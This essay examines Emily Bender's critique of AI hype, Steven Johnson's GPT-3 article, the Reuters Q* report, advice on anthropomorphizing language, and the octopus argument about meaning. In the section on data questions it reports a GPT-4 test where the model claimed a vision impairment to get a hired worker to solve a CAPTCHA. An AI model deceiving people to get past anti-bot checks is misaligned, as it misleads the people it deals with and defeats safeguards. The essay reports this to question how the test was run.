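# Emily Bender's "Resist the Urge to be Impressed" and how to judge claims about language models

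## What was Bender's essay answering?

In April 2022 the linguist Emily M. Bender published "On NYT Magazine on AI: Resist the Urge to be Impressed" on the blogging site Medium. She was replying to *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?* (2022), a long article by Steven Johnson in *The New York Times Magazine* about GPT-3, a computer program that wrote fluent English. Johnson had quoted Bender as a critic, but she thought the article got the overall story wrong. The underlying question was how much evidence a writer should want before telling the public what a machine can do, and it has come up again with every such program since. The description of the essay below relies on Bender's website and other people's accounts, not on the essay's own text.

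### GPT-3 and next-word prediction

A language model is a program that predicts which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a text. If a half-finished email reads "Sadly I won't be able to", for example, Gmail might suggest "attend". The program bases such a suggestion on a list of probabilities for the next word. With invented numbers, it might give "attend" 0.5, "come" 0.2 and "make" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.2 over every other word in its vocabulary. To generate text, it picks a word, usually a likely one, adds it to the end, and computes a new list for the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose. Because each pick is partly random, the same opening can lead to a different page every time.

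The probabilities come from training. Johnson explained the process with a sentence that breaks off after "the very last word of the first". Early in training, the program's guesses are nonsense, such as "satellite" or "puppy", and the right answer, "paragraph", may be thousands of places down the list. The training procedure then strengthens the connections inside the program that favoured "paragraph" and weakens those that favoured the wrong words. It repeats this with other passages an enormous number of times, without anyone writing in a rule that verbs must agree with their subjects.

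GPT-3 was the best-known language model of its time. OpenAI, a San Francisco company that began as a nonprofit, opened it to a small group of developers in the summer of 2020. The model was trained on roughly 700 gigabytes of text from the web and digitized books, and it ran on a supercomputer in Iowa with 285,000 processor cores. From January 2022, users could give it direct instructions ("write an essay about...") as well as opening text to continue.

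### Johnson's article

Johnson spent about seven months on the article, which was almost ten thousand words long. In *The Writing On The Wall*, a newsletter post announcing it, he listed its themes: how next-word prediction works, whether it can produce real understanding, whether bias and falsehood are unavoidable given the training data, and what sort of organization should release a language model.

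Johnson got much of his evidence by typing requests into GPT-3. He asked for an essay on metafiction in Italo Calvino's novels and got five tidy paragraphs; a Google search found none of their sentences. He asked for a paper comparing Brian Eno's music to a dolphin, a pairing so odd that GPT-3 was unlikely to have a human essay to paraphrase. The result was clumsy in places, but Johnson doubted that more than a handful of a hundred high school students would have done better. In the newsletter, he also compared GPT-3 with its predecessor, GPT-2. The *New Yorker* writer John Seabrook had once given GPT-2 the opening of a 1950s profile of Ernest Hemingway, and the continuation included a puddle of red gravy in the front yard. Given the same opening, GPT-3 produced a believable visit to New York, with breakfast at the Algonquin Hotel and an evening at the Stork Club. Johnson assumed that such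 details were made up. GPT-3's version was clearly more plausible, though one prompt is a small sample.

The report about computer code was perhaps the more surprising one. A few months after GPT-3's release, OpenAI's staff found that it could write software, although they had not deliberately included code in the training data. The web pages in that data contained many programs alongside plain descriptions of what the programs did, and that was apparently enough. OpenAI then built Codex, a specialized tool that turned ordinary instructions into code in a dozen programming languages. Johnson added that GPT-3 could already draft leases and licensing agreements.

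He based a forecast on this, mostly in the conditional. If the trajectory continued, software like GPT-3 could change how people search for information within a few years. Instead of skimming a page of links, they would ask a question and get a clear, accurate answer. A company might train a language model to replace its human technical support. He attributed the most optimistic version of the search forecast to "the GPT-3 true believers", which distances it somewhat from his own view.

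Johnson gave evidence on both sides of the question of whether intelligence was emerging in these systems, and wrote that no one really knew. As evidence that it was, he cited Gopher, a model from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, whose results on a reading comprehension test suggested the level of an average high school student. He also reproduced an exchange between a Google researcher and the company's LaMDA model about a woman whose glasses someone has moved while she is out of the room. LaMDA answered that she would look where she had left them. As evidence against, he noted that language models still did poorly at logic and mathematics. He also said outright that they are not conscious.

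Johnson gave the critics considerable space. Bender and her co-authors called models like GPT-3 "stochastic parrots". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called GPT-3's output pastiche with no grasp of the underlying ideas. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that understanding language requires understanding the world. To follow "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower", a reader has to know what vehicles are and what passing is. Johnson also showed that GPT-3 could produce falsehoods. When he asked for an essay about a Belgian chemist he had invented, the program supplied a birth date, a home town and a scientific career. Language models could also produce racist text, conspiracy theories and life-threatening medical advice, and he traced all these failures to the need to scrape the wider web for training data. He also included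 Meredith Whittaker of the watchdog group AI Now, who asked whether anyone should want these systems at all.

Then came the conclusion. However the training problem turned out, he wrote, one thing was clear: "The machines have acquired language."

### Bender and the stochastic parrots paper

Bender works in computational linguistics, the study of human language with computers. She took her doctorate at Stanford in 2000, joined the University of Washington in 2003 and founded its computational linguistics program (Parvi, 2022). Much of her research uses explicit grammatical rules, which GPT-3 did without. With colleagues, she built the Grammar Matrix, a starter kit for writing such rules for the world's languages. In 2020, she and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

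She reached a much wider public with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper defines a language model as a system that joins together linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities of how those forms combine, without any reference to meaning. Bender and her three co-authors worried about the money and energy needed to train ever larger models. They objected to training models on collections of web text too large for anyone to document or check, since a model reproduces the prejudices in its data. They also expected people to trust fluent text more than it deserves, because readers are used to text written by a person and will supply the meaning themselves.

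The 2022 AI Index Report soon provided a measurement related to the worry about bias. It compared a 2021 model of 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with a 2018 model of 117 million. The larger model showed 29% more toxicity when testers tried to elicit it, a modest increase for a model about 2,400 times the size. The technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger quoted this comparison in his summary of Johnson's article.

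The paper was already famous for a dispute at Google. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team, and colleagues at the company objected strongly to an early version of the paper in late 2020. She left soon afterwards. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned.

Johnson told his readers that, on the parrots view, the software used randomization to remix sentences by human authors. His Google search was a fair reply to that version of the claim, because nobody had written those sentences about Calvino before. But the paper's definition concerns linguistic forms, which can be as small as a word or a piece of one, and a program that joins words by probability will produce new sentences. The search therefore ruled out copying but did not count against Bender's actual claim.

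### The reply

*Media*, a list of press coverage on Bender's university website, dates the essay 17 April 2022, two days after Johnson's article appeared. A bookmarking site that lists the essay, *On NYT Magazine on AI* (2022), gives 2 May instead. Bender's own date seems better, since the listed version opens with a note that an audio recording is now available, and the May date may belong to a revision. Bender puts Johnson's article under "Pieces that need contextualizing", her heading for articles that quote her but, in her opinion, get the overall story wrong.

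The fullest independent account of what Bender objected to is *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, published that September by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022). Pitfall 15 is presenting a technology's limits as the views of "skeptics", as if the experts who explain those limits could not see its potential. The example is Johnson's sentence beginning "Some skeptics argue that the software is capable only of blind mimicry". They think he cast Bender and others as skeptics instead of engaging with their points, and they refer readers to Bender's essay for the detailed case. Pitfall 10 is using deep-sounding terms for banal operations. For this one, they credit Bender's work on hype and cite Johnson's phrase "the elemental act of next-word prediction" as an example.

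Johnson's article quoted critics at length but was still unfair to them, and the best evidence is how he treated Bender's own words. In an email he quoted, she denied that the field had taken "some step over a threshold" toward AI. She wrote that what had changed was the hardware, software and economics that let companies gather and process enormous amounts of data, along with a culture that let them get away with not curating it. Near the end of the article, Johnson announced that "we have crossed an important threshold", giving as his reason that people were now seriously debating how to teach values to software. But debate about a claim is not evidence that it is true, and he had not answered Bender in between. He also wrote that no one knew whether the programs understood anything, then introduced the dolphin essay as a way to "detect this emergent comprehension", which assumes that they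 do.

The label "skeptics" by itself makes an argument about evidence look like a difference in temperament. A reader can then take a position halfway between skeptics and believers without asking which side has supported its claims. To that extent, Bender's complaint about the framing seems right.

The checklist is still too hard on Johnson in places. He did engage with the critics. He used the Google search and the dolphin essay to try to test whether GPT-3 merely paraphrased, though this was the wrong claim to test. He qualified the phrase about next-word prediction in the same sentence, with "if intelligence is the right word for it". "Elemental" can also mean basic, and Bender would say roughly the same of the operation. In the newsletter he called the parrots paper essential reading. Anyone who finished the magazine article in 2022 would have known that GPT-3 invented facts and that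 serious scholars doubted it understood anything, which was more than much AI coverage offered at the time.

Readers took different things from the article. A blog post titled *Artificial Intelligence Is Mastering Language!*, written the day the article came out, reproduced the passages on GPT-3's fluency and the forecast for search and customer service, but none of the critics' arguments. Wladawsky-Berger, by contrast, gave much of his summary to the cautions about stochastic parrots, missing common sense, and whether anyone could trust the output. Two bloggers prove very little, but they show that a reader could find the cautions and that an enthusiastic one could pass over them.

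There are few early responses to Bender's essay itself. In June 2022 a Twitter user, Nicholas Teague, recommended it in answer to a question about the best critical writing on AI. He said he usually found AI ethicists prone to oversimplify, but thought this piece captured some of the nuances of large language models. In the blog post introducing their checklist, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan named Bender first among the people whose efforts against hype in news reporting had inspired them. They had reviewed more than 50 articles from five publications, so they at least thought the faults she found in one article were common.

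Bender made her central advice, "Resist the Urge to be Impressed", the title of her essay. Its immediate audience was people who write and read about AI in the press. Soon after, in an opinion piece in *The Seattle Times* on 11 May 2022, she urged readers not to be dazzled by claims of "artificial intelligence". On 29 July, in a talk to cognitive scientists, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2022), she asked researchers to analyze claims about AI capabilities critically. In a later social media thread, she repeated the phrase from the title and addressed it to everyone, "but especially journalists".

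## How does Bender say a capability claim should be examined?

Bender also demonstrated her method in the thread where she repeated her title phrase. She posted it in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. She was answering Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), a news report about an unreleased system called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). According to Reuters, several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Given vast computing resources, Q* could reportedly solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students. Some people at OpenAI thought it might be a breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at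 most economically valuable tasks.

### The Q* report

Bender told her followers to read the article first and look for the hype themselves. Then she went through it passage by passage.

Reuters attributed the story to two unnamed people "familiar with the matter". The researchers who wrote the letter did not respond to questions, and OpenAI declined to comment. Bender thought this was even worse evidence than the unreviewed papers that companies post on their own websites. Readers could not tell whether the person who described Q* had run it, watched a demonstration or heard about it from a colleague. Anonymous sources still have some value, since employees often have no permission to talk.

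No one outside OpenAI had checked the claim either. Reuters had not seen the letter and said it could not independently verify what Q* could do. Bender asked why, in that case, Reuters had decided the claim was worth reporting. The next morning, Hetzner (2023) retold the story for Fortune in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. He left out Reuters's caveat and added that neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, are "trained just like a human brain would be".

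The letter's role in the dismissal now looks doubtful. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter, though 9to5Mac pointed out that this claim also came from just one person. In court in 2026, former board member Helen Toner said there had been "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) reported that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Her account is compatible with Reuters' statement that the letter was one grievance among several, but it fits less well with Reuters' description of the letter and the algorithm as "key developments".

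Bender's questions about data come from a detour in the thread about a test of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers reported that the model had claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs. Bender objected that the write-up did not describe the experimental settings. She wanted to know the input, the output and, "as always", the training data. If the testers' instructions had suggested making an excuse, the result would mean much less. A full record of the output would show whether they had picked one striking exchange from many. And if the training data contains a test's questions and answers, a program may simply reproduce them.

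The same questions apply to Q*. Reuters did not report which problems the researchers used, how many Q* solved, or whether similar solutions were in its training data.

Bender also complained that OpenAI had posted its GPT-4 report on its website without peer review, in which independent experts examine a paper before publication. Reviewers could have demanded the missing details. However, one reader replied that reviewers in AI may share the field's enthusiasm. Peer review also doesn't usually involve rerunning the experiment. Giving outsiders the inputs and access to the system would be more useful, because they could then try it themselves.

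Her remark about the mathematics is less convincing. She wrote that a calculator powered by a tiny solar cell can also do grade-school math, and "undoubtedly" more reliably. But a calculator only does sums that someone has already set up, and solving a word problem also requires working out which sum to do. Reuters did not specify which kind of problem Q* had solved, so the comparison might have been fair or very unfair. Bender also had no output from Q* with which to judge its reliability.

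She then examined Reuters's description of generative AI as "good at writing". Bender answered that people write to refine and share their ideas, whereas the software is designed to produce plausible text. She also repeated the parrots paper's point that readers supply the meaning.

Reuters also wrote that AGI "can generalize, learn and comprehend", using the present tense for something that nobody had built. Bender replied that AGI "is not a thing" and therefore can't do anything. She expected to be asked for proof, and answered that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the extraordinary claim, and that such claims need extraordinary evidence that peer reviewers have scrutinized. The basic rule is sensible, especially for an unreleased system like Q*, because outsiders could not have disproved the claims about it.

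The thread ends with the stories Bender would rather see, all of which a reporter can investigate without settling whether a machine thinks. They cover who has no way to challenge decisions that organizations make with automated systems, whose data companies are stealing and whose labor they are exploiting, how mass surveillance is spreading, and what happens to the natural environment and the supply of reliable information.

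Some of her questions assume their answers, though. A reporter would have to establish that something was "stolen" or someone was "exploited." A later guide by Kapoor and the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen is more neutral. It advises reporters to question the data and research a company's labor practices, according to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center. Other critics of the industry doubt that exposing hype is enough. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, call it "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on, and point to visas revoked because of AI tools and to a jobs crisis. Such harms can occur even when the technology works as advertised.

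### Replacing anthropomorphizing language

Bender later developed the wording check into detailed advice with Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen. Their *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (January 2026) revived a complaint about "wishful mnemonics" that the computer scientist Drew McDermott had made fifty years earlier. A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what the program is supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

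In June, Bender and Inie (2026) published a practical guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, which recommends describing a system by what people build it or use it to do. It advises writers to present people as the ones acting and to avoid metaphors of thought. "Image recognition" becomes "image labeling", "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", and a chatbot is "good for" a task instead of "good at" it. The guide also advises against language that gives a program feelings, such as saying it "struggles". Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, explains that the study behind the guide has eight categories of anthropomorphizing language. One category is biological metaphors, such as a model that "consumes" data.

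Reuters stated that "the new model was able to solve certain mathematical problems". Following the advice, a reporter might instead write, "OpenAI researchers entered certain mathematical problems into the new model, and its output matched the correct solutions." To write this, the reporter has to know who ran the test, what they entered and how they checked the output. The Reuters article lacked these facts. The rewrite also makes it fairly obvious that the next question is how often the output matched.

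Other replacements lose information. Bender and Inie would replace "hallucination", the usual word for a model's invented facts, with "undesirable output". But an insult or a badly formatted table is also undesirable output, and a reader may need to know which occurred. For "AI agent", software that can take actions such as booking a flight, they propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because they like its unpleasant acronym. The joke has a serious purpose, but "unverified" is also a claim about the system, and a reporter would need evidence for it. Bender and Inie admit that some of their phrases are clunky and invite better ones.

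### Does the wording change readers' trust?

Bender and Inie state flatly in the January article that anthropomorphizing language promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. They had already helped test a version of this claim, and the results mostly did not support it.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), a team including Inie, Druga and Bender showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two legal advice systems. The researchers wrote two short descriptions of each product, one anthropomorphizing and one plain. An assistant called Cameron, for example, was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other. For each pair, they chose at random which product got the anthropomorphizing description and gave the other its plain one. They asked which product participants would trust more for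 their own use and which would give its users better output. A first group of 333 people answered both questions, and a second group of 621 answered only one.

Overall, the wording made almost no difference. On personal trust, participants chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51% to 49%, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.14). On better output, they chose the human-like description 2,529 times and the plain one 2,439 times. With this many choices, the study would very probably have detected an overall preference of 53%.

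There were exceptions for particular products. When asked about personal trust, participants in the first group chose descriptions that implied thinking 56.5% of the time. Those descriptions were of recommender systems and personal assistants. For the second group, the researchers used this kind of wording for tutoring and shopping products instead, and participants chose it 49.8% of the time. The first group preferred the plain descriptions of the drones, but the second group did not. The researchers ran dozens of statistical tests, so a few of these results may be due to chance.

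Some participants' comments showed that the plain wording had created a false impression of its own, which is perhaps the most awkward finding for the advice. One person who had read the plain description of Cameron said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realizing that it was meant to be AI. Another thought a legal product was probably more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but the plain description had called neural networks "weighted networks".

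The researchers acknowledge that the experiment has clear limits. People chose quickly between imaginary products without seeing any output, and some distrusted both. Years of hearing about "intelligent" machines could affect people in ways that an 80-word description cannot. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) lists many user studies in which seeing a system as human-like did affect trust, reliance and emotional attachment. But a voice or a simulated personality may affect people much more than a journalist's choice of verb.

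Accuracy is therefore a better argument for plain wording than trust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Melanie Mitchell's similar advice to write that a system's output contains an answer, rather than that the system "knows" it. The plainer wording is true whether or not the system understands anything. Researchers often give an everyday word a narrow technical sense. *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* calls it "glosslighting" when someone uses such a word for its human associations, then falls back on the technical definition when challenged. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, adds an argument about accountability, pointing out that responsibility seems vaguer when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed the system.

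### Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist

Kapoor and Narayanan make many of the same points in their September 2022 checklist. Their eighteen pitfalls include attributing agency to AI, comparing it with human intelligence, repeating a company's publicity terms and treating its staff as neutral experts. Hetzner's sentence about the human brain clearly makes the comparison they warn against.

The checklist is more helpful than Bender's thread for examining studies and statistics. In one of its examples, a New York Times article on AI in schools cited a study as evidence that machine learning raises student performance, but the study did not mention machine learning. The same article described a grading program that "teaches itself how to score", although the program only compared students' answers with correct ones that people had supplied. In another example, a Bloomberg report described a crime-forecasting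 algorithm as having "90% accuracy" without explaining the figure. If 90% of city blocks had no crime in a given week, a program that always predicted no crime would also be 90% accurate.

Some of the pitfalls are too broad. Kapoor and Narayanan object to comparing AI with human skills because the tools work only in a narrow range of settings. That is a good reason for reporters to name the setting, but they should still include fair comparisons with people on the same task, which are often the most informative results available.

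They also list unjustified claims about future progress, citing a 2021 New York Times prediction that chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the checklist appeared. The criticism was still fair, because the newspaper had given no evidence for its prediction, and a poorly supported claim can turn out to be true. Reuters also had little evidence for the optimism about AI and mathematics in its Q* story, though that optimism looks much better in hindsight.

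### Which checks depend on Bender's views about AI?

The checks on sources, verification, inputs, outputs and training data do not depend on any view about AI, so someone who expects AGI next year has as much reason to use them as Bender does. They also work on negative claims. If a critic reports that a model cannot do arithmetic, readers should ask which model, which problems and how many attempts. The wording check is also neutral as long as it only requires writers to describe what happened before interpreting it.

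The demand for "extraordinary" evidence is harder to apply neutrally. Suppose a test result is 20 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand should now give it about 69%. Someone who started at 0.1% should raise that only to about 2%. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence but started with different expectations of the technology. The burden of proof is a reason for a reporter to ask for evidence, but it doesn't determine how much is enough.

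If "AGI is not a thing" means that no such system existed in November 2023, few people would have disagreed, and Reuters was wrong to use the present tense. But Bender also objects to the concept itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term AI has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that even human intelligence is ill-defined. This doesn't refute OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns performance at economically valuable tasks and doesn't mention comprehension. The definition is vague about which tasks count, but people could make it precise enough to test.

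Bender assumes even more about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. She called fears of an AI takeover "unscientific nonsense" and a form of hype, because they make the software seem powerful. But a warning can make a company's software seem powerful and still be correct. She also thought that reporting the subject as a debate did the public a disservice, which follows only if one side has already been shown to be wrong. She did not need these claims to criticize the Q* story. Reuters had not read the letter, and its sources did not specify the safety concerns in it, so the article contained no real evidence of danger.

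The wording advice also stops being neutral at one point. Bender and Inie write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. If that is right, no test score could justify calling a system intelligent, and asking a company for better test results would not help. Evidence about performance can't settle this disagreement, because Bender's position depends on her view of language and understanding, which she and Koller set out in their 2020 paper on form and meaning.

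## Does Bender's theory of meaning say what language models can do?

In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, used their argument about form and meaning to criticize how researchers described their own models. The developers of BERT, a leading language model of the time, had trained it to guess whether one sentence follows another, and wrote that this produced a model that "understands sentence relationships". Bender and Koller thought such wording was a gross overclaim if "understands" had its everyday sense, and needed a definition if it did not.

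### The argument from form

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, specifically a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the purpose for which a speaker uses e. Understanding e means working out i.

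If a guest says "It's cold in here", for example, i may be a request to close the window. The sentence's standing meaning, s, is that the temperature is low, no matter who says it. A listener gets from e to s by knowing English, and from s to i by knowing the situation and guessing what the guest has in mind.

Bender and Koller argue that a language model, by which they mean any system trained only to predict text, cannot learn meaning. Its training data contains expressions without the intents or standing meanings that go with them, and a system cannot learn how two things are connected if it only ever receives one of them. On this argument, the model's size, its design and the amount of text make no difference. Bender later told TIME that anyone who expects a system to learn what isn't in its training data is "expecting magic".

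Bender and Koller illustrated this with computer code. Suppose researchers train a model on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without showing it what any of them does when run, and then ask it to run one. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous because the training data lacks the information the model would need. Colleagues replied that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

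The colleagues had found the weak step in the argument, which is treating expressions and intents as two unrelated lists. People write about the world, so the order of their words depends partly on what the world is like, and a program that predicts those words very well may need to represent some of that. Bender and Koller partly agree, since they conclude that BERT learned "some reflection of meaning" that is very useful in practice. How much a model can do with such a reflection is a factual question that no definition of meaning can answer.

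### The octopus

The paper is best known for a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. In Bender's first version the animal was a dolphin, she told IEEE Spectrum in June 2026. Koller suggested an octopus because its surroundings are less like ours.

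One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but they occur in the same sort of messages as "mango" and "nail", and B often answered those with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends that reply, and A is satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller write that O would fail at this point, although in their story the bear eats A before she notices that B isn't the one answering.

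They also typed A's plea into GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A more elaborate prompt didn't produce anything more helpful. Bender used GPT-2's output as the octopus's lines in her May 2023 slides for *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, a class in an introductory course at the University of Washington. In the slides, A first calls for help because a bear is chasing her, and the octopus, O, answers, "The bear is chasing me!"

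Bender and Koller drew a second lesson from the catapult example. O's praise seemed meaningful because A supplied all of its meaning. She assumed that O intended something by it, as nearly everyone who sends an English sentence does. People constantly infer what others mean, and they do it well. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener works out that it means putting a hand inside the coat. People also became attached to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, even when they knew it was a program.

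This is a good reason not to treat fluency as evidence of understanding. It applies best to praise, small talk and essays like those Johnson requested from GPT-3, where the reader's impression is nearly the only test. It doesn't explain text that passes a test that doesn't depend on the reader's impression. For example, if A builds a catapult from instructions that came down the cable and it throws coconuts, her generous reading of the instructions didn't make it work.

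### What the argument predicts about performance

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021), a language technology researcher at New York University, accepted Bender and Koller's argument under some common definitions of meaning, though not all. If meaning is a relation to something outside language, a system that only ever deals with language cannot have it. But he argued that we cannot predict from this alone how well such a system will do tasks that involve only text. He described a translation system that interprets every sentence using a rich internal model of the world. If it built that model from text alone, it could still translate superbly, even though by this definition it would be translating without any reference to meaning.

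Bender and Koller had come close to conceding this. They discussed translation programs trained only on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added that their conclusion could still hold if accurate translation does not require understanding. But someone can defend the thesis this way against any success, by saying that the task never required meaning. This protects the thesis from contrary evidence, but it also means that the thesis predicts no failures.

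Bowman also says the argument supports no strong prediction about models that learn from images as well as text, or that developers later adjust for tasks such as labeling. Bender and Koller had already acknowledged that photos or records of real interactions could supply some of the missing connection to the world, and that their argument did not apply to systems further trained on reading comprehension tests.

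That exception now covers a great deal. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that predicting text from the internet is only one stage of training, and that the models it produces are very different from the ones people use today. Developers also have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. It is debatable whether ratings carry meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, but they are more than raw text.

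Other researchers nevertheless cited the paper for conclusions about performance. Bowman gives the example of Utama and colleagues, who cited it when saying that models do well on language tests merely by exploiting biased patterns in the data. Jang and Lukasiewicz cited it to justify a new training technique, but their model would still learn from form alone, and no technique of that kind could help if Bender and Koller are right.

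These misreadings are partly Bender and Koller's fault, because they do make predictions in the octopus story. They wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversation test, and that what a neural network learns from text is not enough to build a coconut catapult correctly. Their reason was that people keep coming up with new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many replies.

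Later models are strong evidence against this. One of Bender's students wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 "definitely outputs more appropriate responses for the bear situation" and asked how the analysis might change. GPT-4 is an imperfect test because OpenAI had trained it on more than text. But the claim about memorizing already looked wrong for GPT-3, which produced sentences about Calvino that Johnson could not find anywhere online.

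The story probably misleads because O hears about so few subjects. A and B exchange trivial notes about island life and never mention bears, whereas a language model's training data includes an enormous amount about bears, sticks, rope and injuries. An octopus that had learned from all that text might well suggest tying the sticks together, though it could not recognize a bear by sight. Bender and Koller let O listen for as long as he wanted, but more small talk would not have covered more subjects. Their narrower point, that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, still holds, but it is true almost by definition for a system that cannot see the objects.

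Bender has sometimes made a much stronger claim, as in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She may have meant that next-word prediction is not designed to produce true statements, which is fair. Taken literally, though, the comparison is wrong. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, random guessing would get about 25 right and almost never get as many as 60. If a model gets 90, something in its training has made correct answers more likely.

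### Manning, Bubeck and the definition of meaning

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, rejects the definition itself, according to Elizabeth Weil's New York Magazine profile of Bender. He thinks it is too narrow to tie meaning only to things in the world, because a word's meaning also includes the contexts in which it appears, and a language model can learn those from text. This view has some intuitive appeal, since someone who has never seen or heard a bassoon, but has read that it is a large, low-pitched woodwind instrument, surely knows part of what "bassoon" means.

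Bender and Koller argued that "use" in the slogan "meaning is use" refers to people conveying intentions to one another in the real world, not to how words are distributed in a collection of text. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't show that the distribution contributes nothing. Admittedly, the reader of the bassoon article had first learned English by dealing with people and objects.

Bender and Manning debated this on a panel at a computational linguistics conference in July 2022, where they also disagreed about how children learn language. Bender argued that children learn it through their relationships with caregivers, while Manning compared their learning to the self-supervised training of a language model. Her 2020 paper with Koller cites relevant experiments. In one, infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person who interacted with them, but not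 from Mandarin television or radio. In another, toddlers learned words from a speaker who was looking at the same thing they were, but not from one hidden behind a screen. This evidence strongly supports Bender's view of children, but it is weaker support for her and Koller's further claim that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form either, because a machine can process far more words than any child hears and may learn in a different way.

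Bender debated the question again on 25 March 2025, this time with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to find "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in a language model. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that putting text in and getting text out may look like reasoning but only tests how closely a system models its training data. Bubeck thought people could judge understanding only by interacting with a system and probing how deep it could go, so he did not rely on test scores either. He called understanding a continuum and suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand more.

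Neither argument settles whether language models understand. Bender assumes that modeling the data closely and understanding it are different things, which is what the debate was about. Bubeck's suggestion doesn't address the question, since a textbook can also help a reader understand more, and nobody thinks the textbook understands anything. The two could disagree about the word "understand" and still agree on almost any particular result.

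### What "stochastic parrot" means in 2026

In the IEEE Spectrum interview, published on 30 June 2026, Bender said that she had not meant the phrase as an insult, although other people had used it as one. She had been trying to give people outside the industry a vivid sense of what the systems do, as she had with the octopus and with a later phrase, "synthetic text-extruding machines". She may have meant only to describe the systems, but "parroting" is almost never a compliment, and readers could reasonably infer a low opinion of what the models could do.

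Margaret Mitchell, one of her co-authors on the 2021 paper, published her own update the same year. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mitchell distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems built around them, and says the larger systems are not stochastic parrots. She also defends the phrase as a guard against treating AI as human. In the post's view, this is a real problem, but the phrase probably wasn't coined to address it. The post concludes that the parrot critique is refuted on some interpretations and valid on others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition. That isn't quite fair, since the 2021 paper did define the term, but one part of the definition is ambiguous. "Without any reference to meaning" can describe how a model was trained or imply that its output will break down.

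The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio prefers the first interpretation. Salvaggio (2026) reads the 2021 passage line by line, drawing on Mitchell's update, and argues that the passage's claims concern what the generated text is grounded in, not everything a product can include. A chatbot with access to live railway data can correctly report whether a train has left. Salvaggio thinks this access makes the chatbot more useful but changes little about meaning, because the model receives the train's position as more text. He has the most difficulty with the paper's claim that generated text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

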